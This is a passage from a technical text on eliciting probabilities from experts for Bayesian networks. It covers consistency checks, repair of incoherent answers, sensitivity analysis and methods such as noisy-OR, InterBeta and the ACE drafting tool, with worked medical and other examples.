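| Total from her tables | 1,000 | 270 |
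| Total she stated | 1,000 | 400 |

Her tables leave 130 positive tests unexplained. The program can also work out how far she would have to move each answer if she kept the other three:

| Answer she changes | New value | Resulting P(D given T) |
|---|---|---|
| P(T), from 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| P(D), from 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| P(T given not D), from 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| P(T given D), from 0.90 | 2.2, which is impossible | none |

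The arithmetic rules out only the last option. The other three restore coherence but lead to very different conclusions about a patient who tests positive, and choosing between them takes medical knowledge. Perhaps she was thinking of patients already referred to a specialist when she said 40 per cent, and of the general population when she said 10.

A picture might make the conflict easier to see. In *Ratio-Scale Elicitation of Degrees of Support*, Schocken proposes a graph with one bar for the people who have a condition and another for those who don't. A smaller bar inside each shows how many people in that group have the symptom or test result. He designed the graph to make experts consider both groups, because people tend to look only for evidence that confirms a suspected disease.

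Schocken also recommends asking questions in both directions, from disease to symptom and from symptom to disease, because this can expose reversed conditions. If the expert reverses the condition and enters 0.33 for P(T given D), her tables imply that P(D given T) is about 0.15. When the program then asks for P(D given T), she answers 0.33 again, which conflicts with the implied value, and the program can show her both questions together.

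Redundant questions reveal inconsistencies only if the expert answers them independently. If the program displays a figure such as 0.27 and asks whether it looks right, the expert may just agree, so the program should ask for the expert's own figure first.

### Changing what the words mean

The Verbal Elicitor, a program from Monash University, repairs answers given in words. *Knowledge Engineering Tools for Probability Elicitation* (Hope, Nicholson and Korb, 2002) introduced it for experts who cannot supply the accurate numbers that most software requires. The expert chooses a phrase such as "unlikely" for each entry, and the program looks up the phrase's number in a list called the verbal map. Each phrase has a slider for setting its number. The textbook chapter *Knowledge Engineering with Bayesian Networks* recommends making a separate map for each expert and doing this separately from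 the main questioning.

The numbers in a column often fail to sum to 1. In the chapter's example, the four entries of a two-column X-ray table are "probable", "improbable", "uncertain" and "certain". On the Dutch scale, these add up to 0.85 + 0.15 + 0.25 + 1.00 = 2.25, but two columns should add up to 2.

The Verbal Elicitor makes the columns sum to 1 by adjusting the number assigned to each phrase. It repeatedly solves a linear optimisation problem to find numbers that meet this constraint while staying as close as possible to the original values. Rescaling each column separately would also correct the sums, but "probable" could then become 0.85 in one column and 0.70 in another.

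This respects the expert's choice of words, but it can distort their meaning. If "uncertain" and "certain" are in the same column, their values have to fall by 0.25 in total. Lowering "certain" to 0.75 would put it below "probable", and lowering "uncertain" to 0 would make it mean "impossible". If the program measures closeness by adding up the changes, both repairs are equally good. A human interviewer would suspect that the expert had misunderstood a word. The chapter calls "uncertain" ambiguous and suggests "unlikely" in its place. The method seems safe when the totals are slightly off, but much less safe when they are off by 0.25.

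### Turning statements into equations

Druzdzel and van der Gaag's method can check any mixture of statements, including ones that don't correspond to entries in a table. It begins by giving an unknown to each complete state of affairs. For the disease and the test there are four:

- x₁: disease, positive test
- x₂: disease, negative test
- x₃: no disease, positive test
- x₄: no disease, negative test

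None of them can be negative, and they sum to 1. The expert's first three answers become

x₁ + x₂ = 0.10

x₁ = 0.90 × (x₁ + x₂)

x₃ = 0.20 × (x₃ + x₄)

Only the values 0.09, 0.01, 0.18 and 0.72 satisfy all these conditions. Her fourth answer adds x₁ + x₃ = 0.40, which leaves no solution, so the method detects that her statements are inconsistent. A program could then leave out each statement in turn to see whether a solution appears. Leaving out P(T given D) would not produce one, as the table of possible changes showed.

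Experts can also give ranges. Suppose an expert puts P(D) between 0.05 and 0.15, P(T given D) between 0.80 and 1, and P(T given not D) between 0.10 and 0.30. P(T) can then be anything from 0.135 to 0.405, so her estimate of 0.40 is consistent, but only if all three probabilities are near the top of their ranges. Software that only checks whether a solution exists would accept her answers without showing this. Displaying the implied range for P(T) would be more useful.

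When many solutions remain, the program draws joint distributions at random, discards those that break any constraint, and plots the required probability from the rest. Druzdzel and van der Gaag demonstrate this on a network about HIV infection with four yes-or-no variables: infection, needle sharing, intercourse and condom use. They entered four statements, including that needle sharing causes between 10 and 25 per cent of infections, and collected 10,000 distributions that fitted. One probability they needed, that of infection for people who share needles and have intercourse without a condom, could still be anywhere from 0 to 1, but the plot showed which values were more plausible.

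That plausibility depends on the method's assumption that all joint distributions are equally likely before the expert answers, which favours probabilities near 0.5 for each variable. Four yes-or-no variables have 16 complete states, eight of which include infection. In about 95 per cent of random draws, the probabilities of those eight states add up to between 0.27 and 0.73, whereas the actual rate of infection in the United States, according to the paper, is 0.005. Adding a fifth variable would push the draws even closer to 0.5. This bias resembles the drift towards equal shares in human judgement, and it makes the sampled values a poor substitute for missing answers unless the expert has constrained them tightly. The software can still detect contradictions without this assumption.

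The number of unknowns doubles with every yes-or-no variable, so Druzdzel and van der Gaag split the network into small overlapping groups that keep each variable together with its parents. Their program was a slow prototype. When statements were inconsistent, they planned to rank them by how robust they were likely to be and ask the expert to revise the least robust first. They expected qualitative statements, such as "needle sharing makes infection more likely", to be more reliable than numbers. The pig-disease experts provide some support for this, since they agreed much better on order than on numbers.

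### An expert who disagreed with himself

In *Dealing with the Expert Inconsistency in Probability Elicitation*, Monti and Carenini showed an expert the contradictions in his answers while building a network to distinguish migraine, cluster headache and tension headache. The expert, who understood probability and had helped build an earlier medical system, first chose one of six adjacent ranges for each probability. The researchers later selected 24 probabilities that could easily change a diagnosis and elicited them again with reference lotteries in a session of about 90 minutes.

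In a second session of the same length, the expert compared 12 symptoms and other features in pairs, first for migraine patients and then for those with tension headaches. The expert made 66 comparisons for each disease. Only 11 were needed to work out all the ratios, and the other 55 were included to reveal inconsistency.

The technique comes from the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method for ranking preferences. The expert scores each pair from 1 (equally likely) to 9 (absolutely more likely), and the program treats the score as a ratio of probabilities. Take three diseases, and suppose an expert judges A twice as likely as B, and B twice as likely as C. Consistency requires A to be 4 times as likely as C, but she says 8. The program puts the scores in a table:

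| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1 |

It then looks for probabilities p that fit the table M as well as possible, by solving

M p = λ p

for the largest possible λ, the table's principal eigenvalue. With perfectly consistent scores, λ equals n, the number of things compared. Otherwise it is larger. Here λ is 3.054, and the probabilities are 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. A is now about 2.5 times as likely as B, B 2.5 times as likely as C, and A 6.4 times as likely as C, so the program has spread the contradiction over all three comparisons. The result can go straight into a column if A, B and C are the only possible outcomes. Symptoms can occur together, so for them the comparisons give only relative sizes.

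To measure the inconsistency, the program calculates (λ − n)/(n − 1), which is 0.027 in this example, and divides it by the average value for tables filled in at random. For three items that average is a little over 0.5, so the consistency ratio is about 0.05. By the usual rule, anything up to 0.10 is acceptable, so an expert can give a ratio twice as large as her other answers imply and still pass.

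Monti and Carenini's expert also passed, with ratios of 0.05 and 0.06, but they considered him visibly inconsistent and concluded that the threshold was too generous. Part of their evidence was that his comparisons often broke the order of symptoms implied by his lottery answers. This doesn't bear on the threshold, because the ratio measures how well the comparisons agree with one another, and they could agree perfectly while still conflicting with the lottery answers.

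His lottery answers also conflicted with the ranges he had chosen earlier, and some fell outside them. The researchers showed him a diagram of all the conflicts, but he couldn't say which answers were better. When a lottery answer fell outside its range, he settled on the midpoint between that answer and the nearest end of the range. For example, if he had chosen a range of 0.2 to 0.4 and the lottery gave 0.6, he would have settled on 0.5.

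Monti and Carenini call this late confrontation ineffective. The revised numbers were more consistent, but the expert had simply chosen values between his conflicting answers, which suggests that he had not reconsidered his beliefs about headaches. He had warned them from the start that it was very hard to give sensible numbers in this field, and that forcing him to refine his ranges would not necessarily improve them. The questions may also have caused some of the conflicts. He had chosen the ranges for all three diseases side by side and had given migraine and tension headache nearly identical ones, but his lottery answers did not show the same similarity.

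### Columns that break a pattern

A program can also check a table against a general statement about the subject. Suppose an expert says that a higher dose of a drug never makes side effects milder, and then fills in this table:

| Side effects | Under 65, low dose | Under 65, medium | Under 65, high | Over 65, low dose | Over 65, medium | Over 65, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
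| Mild | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Severe | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Every column sums to 1, but for patients over 65, moving from a medium to a high dose lowers the probability of severe side effects from 0.25 to 0.15 and of any side effects from 0.60 to 0.45.

Researchers call the expected pattern monotonicity. Druzdzel and van der Gaag express it as inequalities requiring that, for every level of the outcome, the probability of reaching at least that level must not fall as the parent's value rises, whatever the values of the other parents. The program has to compare these cumulative probabilities because the probability in a single row can rise or fall without breaking the pattern. For example, a stronger dose may make "mild" side effects less likely by turning them into severe ones. The table above requires 12 comparisons, from three pairs of doses,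 two levels and two age groups, and it fails two of them.

The check can fail for different reasons. The expert may have filled in the last two columns the wrong way round, since swapping them would satisfy every inequality. Or the table may be right because doctors give high doses only to the healthiest older patients. The general statement would then need an exception, and a program that silently enforced the pattern would erase something the expert knows.

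The six liver diseases of the HEPAR variable have no natural order, but a program can test one disease against all the others. For example, the expert may expect harmful drugs to make toxic hepatitis more likely. The half of the table for patients without alcoholism is consistent with this, because with harmful drugs the probability of toxic hepatitis rises from 0.087 to 0.157 in patients without gallstones and from 0.004 to 0.042 in patients with them.

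Renooij suggests showing experts a variable's distributions for different parent combinations side by side and asking whether the differences look right, so they don't have to state a rule in advance. This takes little effort, since the expert judges the whole table at once and changes only what surprises her. According to Renooij, the psychologist Ward Edwards called this an antecedent conditions check and found that his expert gave very similar answers on a second occasion when he had kept these relationships in mind. Stable answers may still be inaccurate, since an expert who works out each column from the one beside it will reproduce the whole set, including any mistake in the first column.

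### Repeated questions and untouched entries

Asking the same question again later is the most direct test of whether an expert has a settled opinion. Renooij considers this infeasible for every probability in a network, but a sample would be enough. Repeating 5 per cent of HEPAR's 3,700 numbers would take 185 questions, or a little over an hour at the speed of the Dutch cancer specialists.

A program can use the sample to decide which gaps in its other checks are large enough to raise with the expert. If her repeated answers typically differ by 0.05, a gap of 0.02 between a stated and an implied probability is no reason to interrupt her, but the gap of 0.13 in the disease and test example is. Averaging the two answers also removes some of the random error, but not a bias that affects both. An expert who remembers her first answer may also just repeat it.

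All these checks assume that the numbers came from the expert, but programs also fill in values automatically, and some of these are harder to spot than GeNIe's equal starting values. If the expert gives 0.95 for one of three outcomes, for example, the Verbal Elicitor can divide the remainder equally and enter 0.025 for each of the others, which look like careful estimates of rare events. A program should therefore record whether each number came from the expert, a starting value, a formula or a repair, and show this with a colour or symbol. This label should be copied along with the number, so that defaults copied to other columns are not mistaken for the expert's judgements.

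### Which entries to recheck

An expert can't revisit thousands of entries in an hour, so sensitivity analysis selects entries by their effect on an important result. The program varies one entry, keeps the rest fixed and recalculates the result. Monti and Carenini used this method to choose their 24 probabilities. They had put the probability of fatigue in patients with tension headache at 0.2. It would have had to exceed 0.5 to change the most likely diagnosis for a patient with fatigue from migraine to tension headache. But a tiny change in the probability of another symptom, rocking, among migraine patients was enough to change the diagnosis from cluster headache to migraine.

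Coupé and colleagues add the expert's own uncertainty, by asking for a plausible range with each answer. Their fictitious example predicts whether a cancer patient will fall into a coma within three years. The causes are a brain tumour and a raised level of calcium in the blood, and either is more likely if the cancer has spread. The tables put the probability of a coma at 0.32. Calculating the effect of three entries from their formulas gives:

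| Entry | Answer | Plausible range | Change in P(coma) as the entry goes from 0 to 1 | Change within the plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, if the cancer has spread | 0.20 | 0.05–0.50 | 0.03 | 0.014 |
| Raised calcium, if it has spread | 0.80 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Raised calcium, if it has not | 0.20 | 0.15–0.30 | 0.57 | 0.086 |

The third entry is clearly the top priority for rechecking. The second entry has four times as much influence as the first entry, but the expert is so much surer of the second that rechecking the first could help slightly more.

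The ranking depends on the question the network has to answer. For a patient with severe headaches, let x be the probability of a brain tumour when the cancer has not spread. The probability that this patient has a brain tumour is then

(4x + 0.20) / (x + 3.80)

The expert answered 0.05, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.25. Over that range, the result goes from 0.05 to 0.30, so this one entry could determine whether a doctor orders a scan.

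The analysis saves more work in some networks than in others. Coupé and colleagues entered a typical patient's observations and counted the entries that could affect a chosen result at all. They found 54 of 571 in ALARM, a network for monitoring patients, 32 of 162 in a network for Wilson's disease, and 491 of 807 in one for a congenital heart defect. Many of the entries they counted probably have only a small effect.

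They recommend collecting rough answers for the whole network, refining the influential ones where better information is available and worth obtaining, and then repeating the analysis, because the new numbers can make different entries important. They had little practical experience with this procedure when they proposed it. Varying entries only one or two at a time also underestimates the effect of an error that many of them share, such as a habit of overestimating the probability of every rare disease.

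### Repair or ask?

Some methods of restoring coherence always improve accuracy, as measured by squared error, but others can reduce it. Suppose a doctor gives a disease a probability of 0.7 and its absence 0.5. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.6 and 0.4. If the patient has the disease, the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.34 to 0.32, and if not, from 0.74 to 0.72. The repair helps either way because all coherent pairs lie on a straight line when graphed, and moving the doctor's pair to the nearest point on that line brings it closer to every other point on the line, including the truth. Most programs instead rescale the probabilities proportionally, which doesn't move the pair to the nearest point. Rescaling gives 0.58 and 0.42, and if the patient has the disease, the error rises slightly, from 0.34 to 0.35.

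The guarantee no longer holds when the program has to reconcile answers that multiply together, as in the example with P(T) = 0.40. The repair with the smallest total squared change gives P(D) = 0.14, P(T given D) = 0.91, P(T given not D) = 0.25 and P(T) = 0.34, none of which the expert gave. Suppose her first three answers were right and only the 0.40 was wrong. The repair still reduces the total squared error over all four numbers, from 0.017 to 0.009, because it moves P(T) closer to the truth. But the network stores only the first three numbers, so asking the redundant question about P(T) has made its tables less accurate.

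The headache project comes closest to testing these checks on a real expert, but Monti and Carenini did not compare his revised answers with patient data. Returning conflicts to an expert can also produce a mechanical compromise, as it did in his case, so asking the expert is not necessarily better than letting software make the repair. Monti and Carenini suggest raising each conflict as soon as it arises, while the expert still remembers the reasons for the answers, but they did not try this.

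*Knowledge Engineering with Bayesian Networks* instead recommends asking questions in random order and withholding feedback on consistency until the expert has completed a full set. This keeps her from adjusting later answers to match earlier ones, which would make the redundant questions worthless. The two recommendations are compatible if the set is small. A program could collect the answers for one variable and its redundant question without comment, then show any conflict before moving on.

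The software could automatically correct probabilities that add up to 0.99 instead of 1, along with other gaps that are small compared with how much the expert's answers vary when a question is repeated. For larger conflicts, it should show the conflicting answers and how each possible change would affect the diagnosis, without preselecting a change. It should also offer "I don't know" as an option. The headache expert didn't have that option, and it may have been the most faithful answer he could give for some of his 24 probabilities.

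## Tests of methods that fill a table from a few answers

How an expert enters her numbers matters less when she has fewer to give. In Pittsburgh the bar saved perhaps 7.5 seconds a column. At that rate it would save about two hours over the 1,024 columns of a variable with ten yes-or-no parents. But if the modeller assumes a rule for how the parents combine, the same table may need only 11 answers, and the bar would save less than a minute and a half. Even reference lotteries become practical, since 11 probabilities at five choices each take only 55 choices.

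Each answer also has more influence, because the program uses it to calculate hundreds of columns. If the assumed rule is wrong, many of those columns will be wrong even if the expert answers perfectly.

### Causes that act separately

The best-known rule is noisy-OR, for an effect and causes that are each either present or absent. Each cause that is present has its own chance of producing the effect, and the effect fails to appear only if all of them fail. Let pᵢ be the probability that cause i produces the effect, and let the leak be the probability that something outside the model does. Then

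P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × Π(1 − pᵢ)

where the product covers only the causes that are present. The University of Washington's *NOISY-OR* illustrates the rule with an alarm that either a burglary or an earthquake can set off. If the burglary has a probability of 0.8, the earthquake 0.5 and there is no leak, both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the alarm sounds with probability 0.9. A leak of 0.1 raises this to 0.91. Ten causes require ten such probabilities and a leak.

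There are two ways to ask for pᵢ, named after Henrion and Díez. Henrion's question is how likely the alarm is to sound if there is an earthquake and no burglary, which includes alarms that go off for unknown reasons. Díez's is how likely the earthquake itself is to set it off. The program's calculation has to match the question the expert answered. Suppose ten causes have no effect and the leak is 0.1. The correct answer to Henrion's question is then 0.1 for every cause. If the program puts these answers straight into the formula, it counts the leak 11 times, and with all ten causes present it gives 0.69 instead of 0.1.

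In an experiment Zagorecki and Druzdzel reported in 2004, people gave more accurate probabilities when they answered noisy-OR questions than when they filled in the whole table. Díez's question seemed to work better than Henrion's. These results apply only to systems that follow noisy-OR, so they don't show that the rule suits a given table.

*An Empirical Study of the Use of the Noisy-Or Model* reports little evidence on how the noisy-OR rule affects a network's performance. Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025) review that evidence in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*. In one study, a version of the rule for variables with more than two values fitted up to half of the tables well in two out of three networks. In another, researchers applied noisy-OR to a network for detecting classical swine fever and cautiously concluded that it was good enough for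 diagnosis. It reduced the number of probabilities by only about a quarter, from 470 to 348.

The noisy-OR rule fails when a cause lowers the probability of an effect, because causes in the model can only raise it. In the HEPAR table, among patients who neither drink heavily nor take harmful drugs, gallstones lower the probability of toxic hepatitis from 0.087 to 0.004. Matching this drop would require a pᵢ of −0.09. The rule also fails when causes interact. If each of two drugs alone harms 2 per cent of patients, noisy-OR predicts harm in about 4 per cent of those who take both, even if the combination harms half of them. Anand and Downs, in *An Empirical Validation of Recursive Noisy OR (RNOR) Rule for Asthma Prediction*, describe an extension from 2004 that lets the modeller include such interactions.

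### Mixing the answers for typical cases

The parents in many networks are closely connected, unlike burglaries and earthquakes. In *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, Das gives the example of predicting a small company's efficiency from staff morale, staff training and managerial expertise. Each variable has five levels, from very low to very high, so the table needs 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 distributions. Some of these describe companies the expert can hardly imagine, such as one with very high morale but very poor training and management.

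Das's method asks only about combinations that seem natural to her. For each level of each parent, she decides which levels of the other parents are most likely to go with it, and gives the distribution of efficiency for that combination. This takes 15 distributions. If she thinks that very low morale goes with very low training and expertise, low with low, and so on, the same five combinations serve for all three parents, and she has to give only five distributions. She also gives each parent a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The program calculates every column as

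w₁ × D(morale) + w₂ × D(training) + w₃ × D(expertise)

where D(morale) is the distribution she gave for the natural combination with that level of morale, and so on.

Suppose morale has a weight of 0.5 and the other two parents have 0.25 each. In Das's example, the expert gives very low efficiency a probability of 0.8 when all three parents are very low and 0.005 when all three are very high. For the company with very high morale and very low training and expertise, the formula gives very low efficiency a probability of 0.5 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.40. Very high efficiency also gets 0.40, while average efficiency gets only 0.03.

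Das considers these two peaks a fair reflection of a confusing combination. But an expert who finds such a company hard to imagine might well expect it to be mediocre rather than either excellent or terrible.

Das did not check the method against complete tables, arguing that they seldom exist. Das instead defended the method on the basis that each calculated distribution lies between the ones the expert gave, as it would if she started from those and adjusted them. People may well judge this way, but adjusting from a starting point also causes anchoring bias, so this is a weak argument for the method's accuracy.

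The formula also assumes that a parent's effect doesn't depend on the other parents. Suppose confident staff without training take more risks and do worse than timid ones. Higher morale should then lower an untrained company's efficiency, but the weighted sum will raise it if the expert has linked high morale with high efficiency in the natural combinations.

### Interpolating between the best and worst cases

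InterBeta, a method by Mascaro and Woodberry, avoids the two peaks by averaging the parameters of the distributions instead of the distributions themselves. The expert gives one column for the case where every parent has its best value and another for the case where every parent has its worst. The program fits a beta distribution to each. It then gives every other parent combination a weight w between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and calculates the two parameters of its curve:

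a = w × a(best) + (1 − w) × a(worst)

b = w × b(best) + (1 − w) × b(worst)

Finally, it cuts the curve into equal intervals, one for each value of the variable, and uses the area over each interval as the probability.

Applying this to Das's company shows how much the choice of rule matters. Beta distributions with parameters (7, 1) and (1, 7) come close to the expert's answers for the best and worst companies. With very high morale and very low training and expertise, w is 0.5, so both parameters are 4:

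| Efficiency | All parents very low (Das) | All parents very high (Das) | Mixed company, weighted sum | Mixed company, interpolated curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Low | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| High | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Very high | 0.005 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

Nearly the same answers thus lead to opposite predictions. The difference comes entirely from the rule, which the expert may never have seen.

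In *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input*, Barons, Mascaro and Hanea (2021) tested InterBeta on two tables that groups of experts had filled in completely. For the first table, which has 48 entries, five experts estimated how many of 100 Australian households would have high, marginal, low or very low food security, depending on income, food availability and physical access to food. For the second, ten experts estimated the probability that honeybees would be abundant under eight combinations of weather, environment and disease control. Each exercise took about two days.

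The simplest version of InterBeta gives all parents equal weight, but the experts thought income mattered far more than access or availability, so its estimates were far from theirs for some households. The experts' average probability of high food security was 0.87 when income was high and access good but availability poor, and 0.22 when access and availability were good but income was low. InterBeta gave 0.46 in both cases, because two of the three parents had their best value in each.

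Giving the parents different weights made the match much closer. Barons and colleagues measured the match by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and rises as they differ more. For the food table averaged over the experts, the divergence was 0.05, about the same as when the experts give a yes-or-no outcome a probability of 0.50 and the method gives it 0.65. For the averaged honeybee table, it was 0.006, equivalent to 0.50 against about 0.555.

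These figures are a best case because Barons and colleagues used a program, rather than experts, to find the weights that best reproduced each completed table. This amounts to assuming that experts can describe their own thinking perfectly. In practice, an interviewer would ask the expert which parent matters most and how important each of the others is by comparison, for example "80% as important". The weights are the most influential answers, but Blomaard and colleagues know of no structured procedure for eliciting them.

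### How the methods compare

Blomaard and colleagues compared InterBeta with two other methods, ranked nodes and functional interpolation, on tables from three projects. The ranked nodes method places each parent's values at equal steps on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines the parents' positions, for instance as a weighted average, and spreads the probability around the result in a bell curve cut off at both ends. The expert has to find suitable weights and a curve width by trial and error. In functional interpolation, the expert fills in a full column for every combination of the parents' best and worst values.

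Their largest table came from a network about polar bears and has three parents. The published figures imply 72 columns and 288 entries. "Agreement" is the share of columns in which the calculated table and the experts' table have the same most likely value:

| Method | Answers needed | Divergence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, equal weights | 8 | 0.23 | 71% |
| InterBeta, a weight for each parent | 11 | 0.13 | 76% |
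| InterBeta, a weight for each parent value | 18 | 0.12 | 74% |
| InterBeta, a weight for each column | 78 | 0.03 | 82% |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 0.35 | 57% |
| Functional interpolation | 32 | 0.25–0.38 | 61–71% |

Three weights improved InterBeta considerably, but the next seven answers added almost nothing. Blomaard and colleagues therefore recommend one weight per parent. Even with the best possible weights, though, this version's most likely value differs from the experts' in about 17 of the table's 72 columns, which could change the diagnosis in a diagnostic network.

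The ranking of methods may not hold for other tables. Blomaard and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, without InterBeta, in which functional interpolation handled strong influences and uncertainty best but required more answers. When Blomaard and colleagues count answers, they treat a weight as no harder to give than a probability, which nobody has tested. They also used a computer to choose every method's inputs to fit the completed tables.

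More answers did not always help. When Blomaard and colleagues added a third column to InterBeta, for parents with middling values, agreement rose from 76 to 81 per cent but divergence also rose, from 0.13 to 0.65. The new curves may have given almost no probability to a few outcomes that the experts considered possible, which increases divergence sharply.

A more promising change, called ExtraBeta, lets the expert choose which two columns to fill in. She may never have seen a case with every parent variable in its worst state, but she can probably describe a fairly bad one. In tests on the honeybee tables, ExtraBeta became more accurate as the difference between the two chosen cases grew.

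InterBeta and ranked nodes both require values with a natural order, so they suit the severity of side effects but not the six liver diseases. With one weight per parent, InterBeta also assumes that parents don't interact. More rain, for example, may help a crop on dry soil and ruin it on waterlogged soil, but a single weight for rain would shift the predicted harvest in the same direction on both. Giving every column its own weight solves this problem but requires nearly as many answers as there are columns.

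### Grouping parents that interact

Changing the graph can reduce the number of answers while keeping some interactions. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, tested five such changes on a table that gives the probability of anxiety for 24 combinations of depression, high blood pressure, sex and sleep duration. The table comes from a network based on 205,087 Spanish health records, so the comparison is with data and not with experts' opinions. Dividing the published total errors by 24 gives the average error per column:

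| Change | Probabilities needed | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one parent | 12 | 2.7 |
| Merge two parents into one | 8 | 2.1 |
| Sort all combinations into two groups | 2 | 5.3 |
| Let each parent act separately | 9 | 2.3 |
| Let groups of parents act separately | 14 | 1.5 |

Merging two parents did well for the number of answers it needs. The best merger replaced blood pressure and sleep with a single yes-or-no variable, which is "yes" only for people who have high blood pressure and sleep more than nine hours, so the two can interact. In Drury and colleagues' figures, merging scored better than letting each parent act separately, although their text says the reverse.

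The last row shows the model from *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, which allows interactions within a group of parents but not between groups. It was the most accurate but saved the least work. Its best version put blood pressure in one group and the other three parents in another, and the larger group alone needed 12 probabilities. These probabilities describe a hidden mechanism between the parents and anxiety, which may not correspond to anything a doctor can observe, so a doctor might find the 12 questions harder to answer than the original 24.

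Anxiety was rare in many of the 24 groups, so some errors of two percentage points could be large compared with the true probability. These are also the smallest errors each change allows, found by a program that used the complete table to choose the structure and the numbers. An expert without the table would have to use her knowledge of the subject to choose among more than eight million ways to sort 24 combinations into two sets.

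### A draft for the expert to correct

A program can also use a simple rule to produce a first draft of the table and leave the exceptions to the expert. Hassall, Dailey and colleagues (2019), in *Facilitating the elicitation of beliefs for use in Bayesian Belief modelling*, built a free tool called ACE that does this. It asks how important each parent is compared with the others, and whether higher values of that parent make higher values of the child more or less likely. If neither is true, the expert puts the parent's values in order of their effect.

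ACE places each parent's values at equal steps from 0 to 1 and calculates a weighted average for each column of the table. Suppose surface water (none, some or lots) matters twice as much for car crashes as visibility (good or poor). With some water and poor visibility, the score is (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/3 = 0.67. If the child has two values, this score is the probability of the higher one. If it has more, the probabilities follow a straight line across its values. With four values, a score of 0.8 gives probabilities of 0.14, 0.21, 0.29 and 0.36.

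The expert can then change any number in the draft. A bar chart shows all the columns side by side, and she can sort them by the parents' importance to see whether the pattern looks right. ACE warns her about suspicious features, such as middle values that she has left unchanged throughout. She can also record her confidence in the answers as low, medium or high.

The draft needs this correction because the slope severely limits the probabilities it can give. With three values, the middle one always gets one third and neither of the others can exceed 5/9, or about 0.56, even in the most extreme column. With two values, the draft has the opposite problem and gives probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 when all the parents are at their extremes.

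Hassall and colleagues tested ACE with eight volunteers on a road safety network that needs more than 150 probabilities. Each volunteer had 25 minutes to complete as many tables as possible with ACE's automatic draft and 25 minutes to do the same by hand. Half started with each method. The volunteers finished more tables with the draft, and most tables were similar with both methods. All eight preferred the draft, especially for variables with several parents, though some thought the tables they filled in by hand might be more detailed.

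One difference between the two methods came from parents that interact. A volunteer believed that a cycle lane usually makes a road safer, but makes it less safe where there have already been many crashes and more than one death. The table filled in by hand included this exception, but the draft applied the usual trend everywhere and the volunteer did not correct it.

Such omissions were common. In the test and in four workshops on soil health, where 27 experts used the draft and 13 worked by hand, people made few changes to the draft before moving on to the next table. Hassall and colleagues attribute this to lack of time and low confidence. The draft may also anchor experts more strongly than equal starting values do, because it already reflects their own answers. The volunteers disagreed about which of their tables was closer to what they believed. Some said they had lost track of the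 parents' importance when working by hand, and others said they should have edited the draft. The test had no independent record of their beliefs, so it cannot show which method represented those beliefs more accurately.

The method in *Maximum entropy based quantification for probability elicitation* drafts a table without imposing a trend. It takes whatever constraints the experts state and chooses the probabilities that add the least further information. If the expert says only that one of six diseases has a probability of 0.725, each of the other five gets 0.055. The drawback is that the method divides the remainder equally, and experts' own answers also tend to drift toward equal probabilities.

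Hassall and colleagues suggest that experts who are short of time look for the scenarios that break the general trend and edit only those. It might work better to ask experts for these exceptions before showing them the draft table, when they can't simply accept it.
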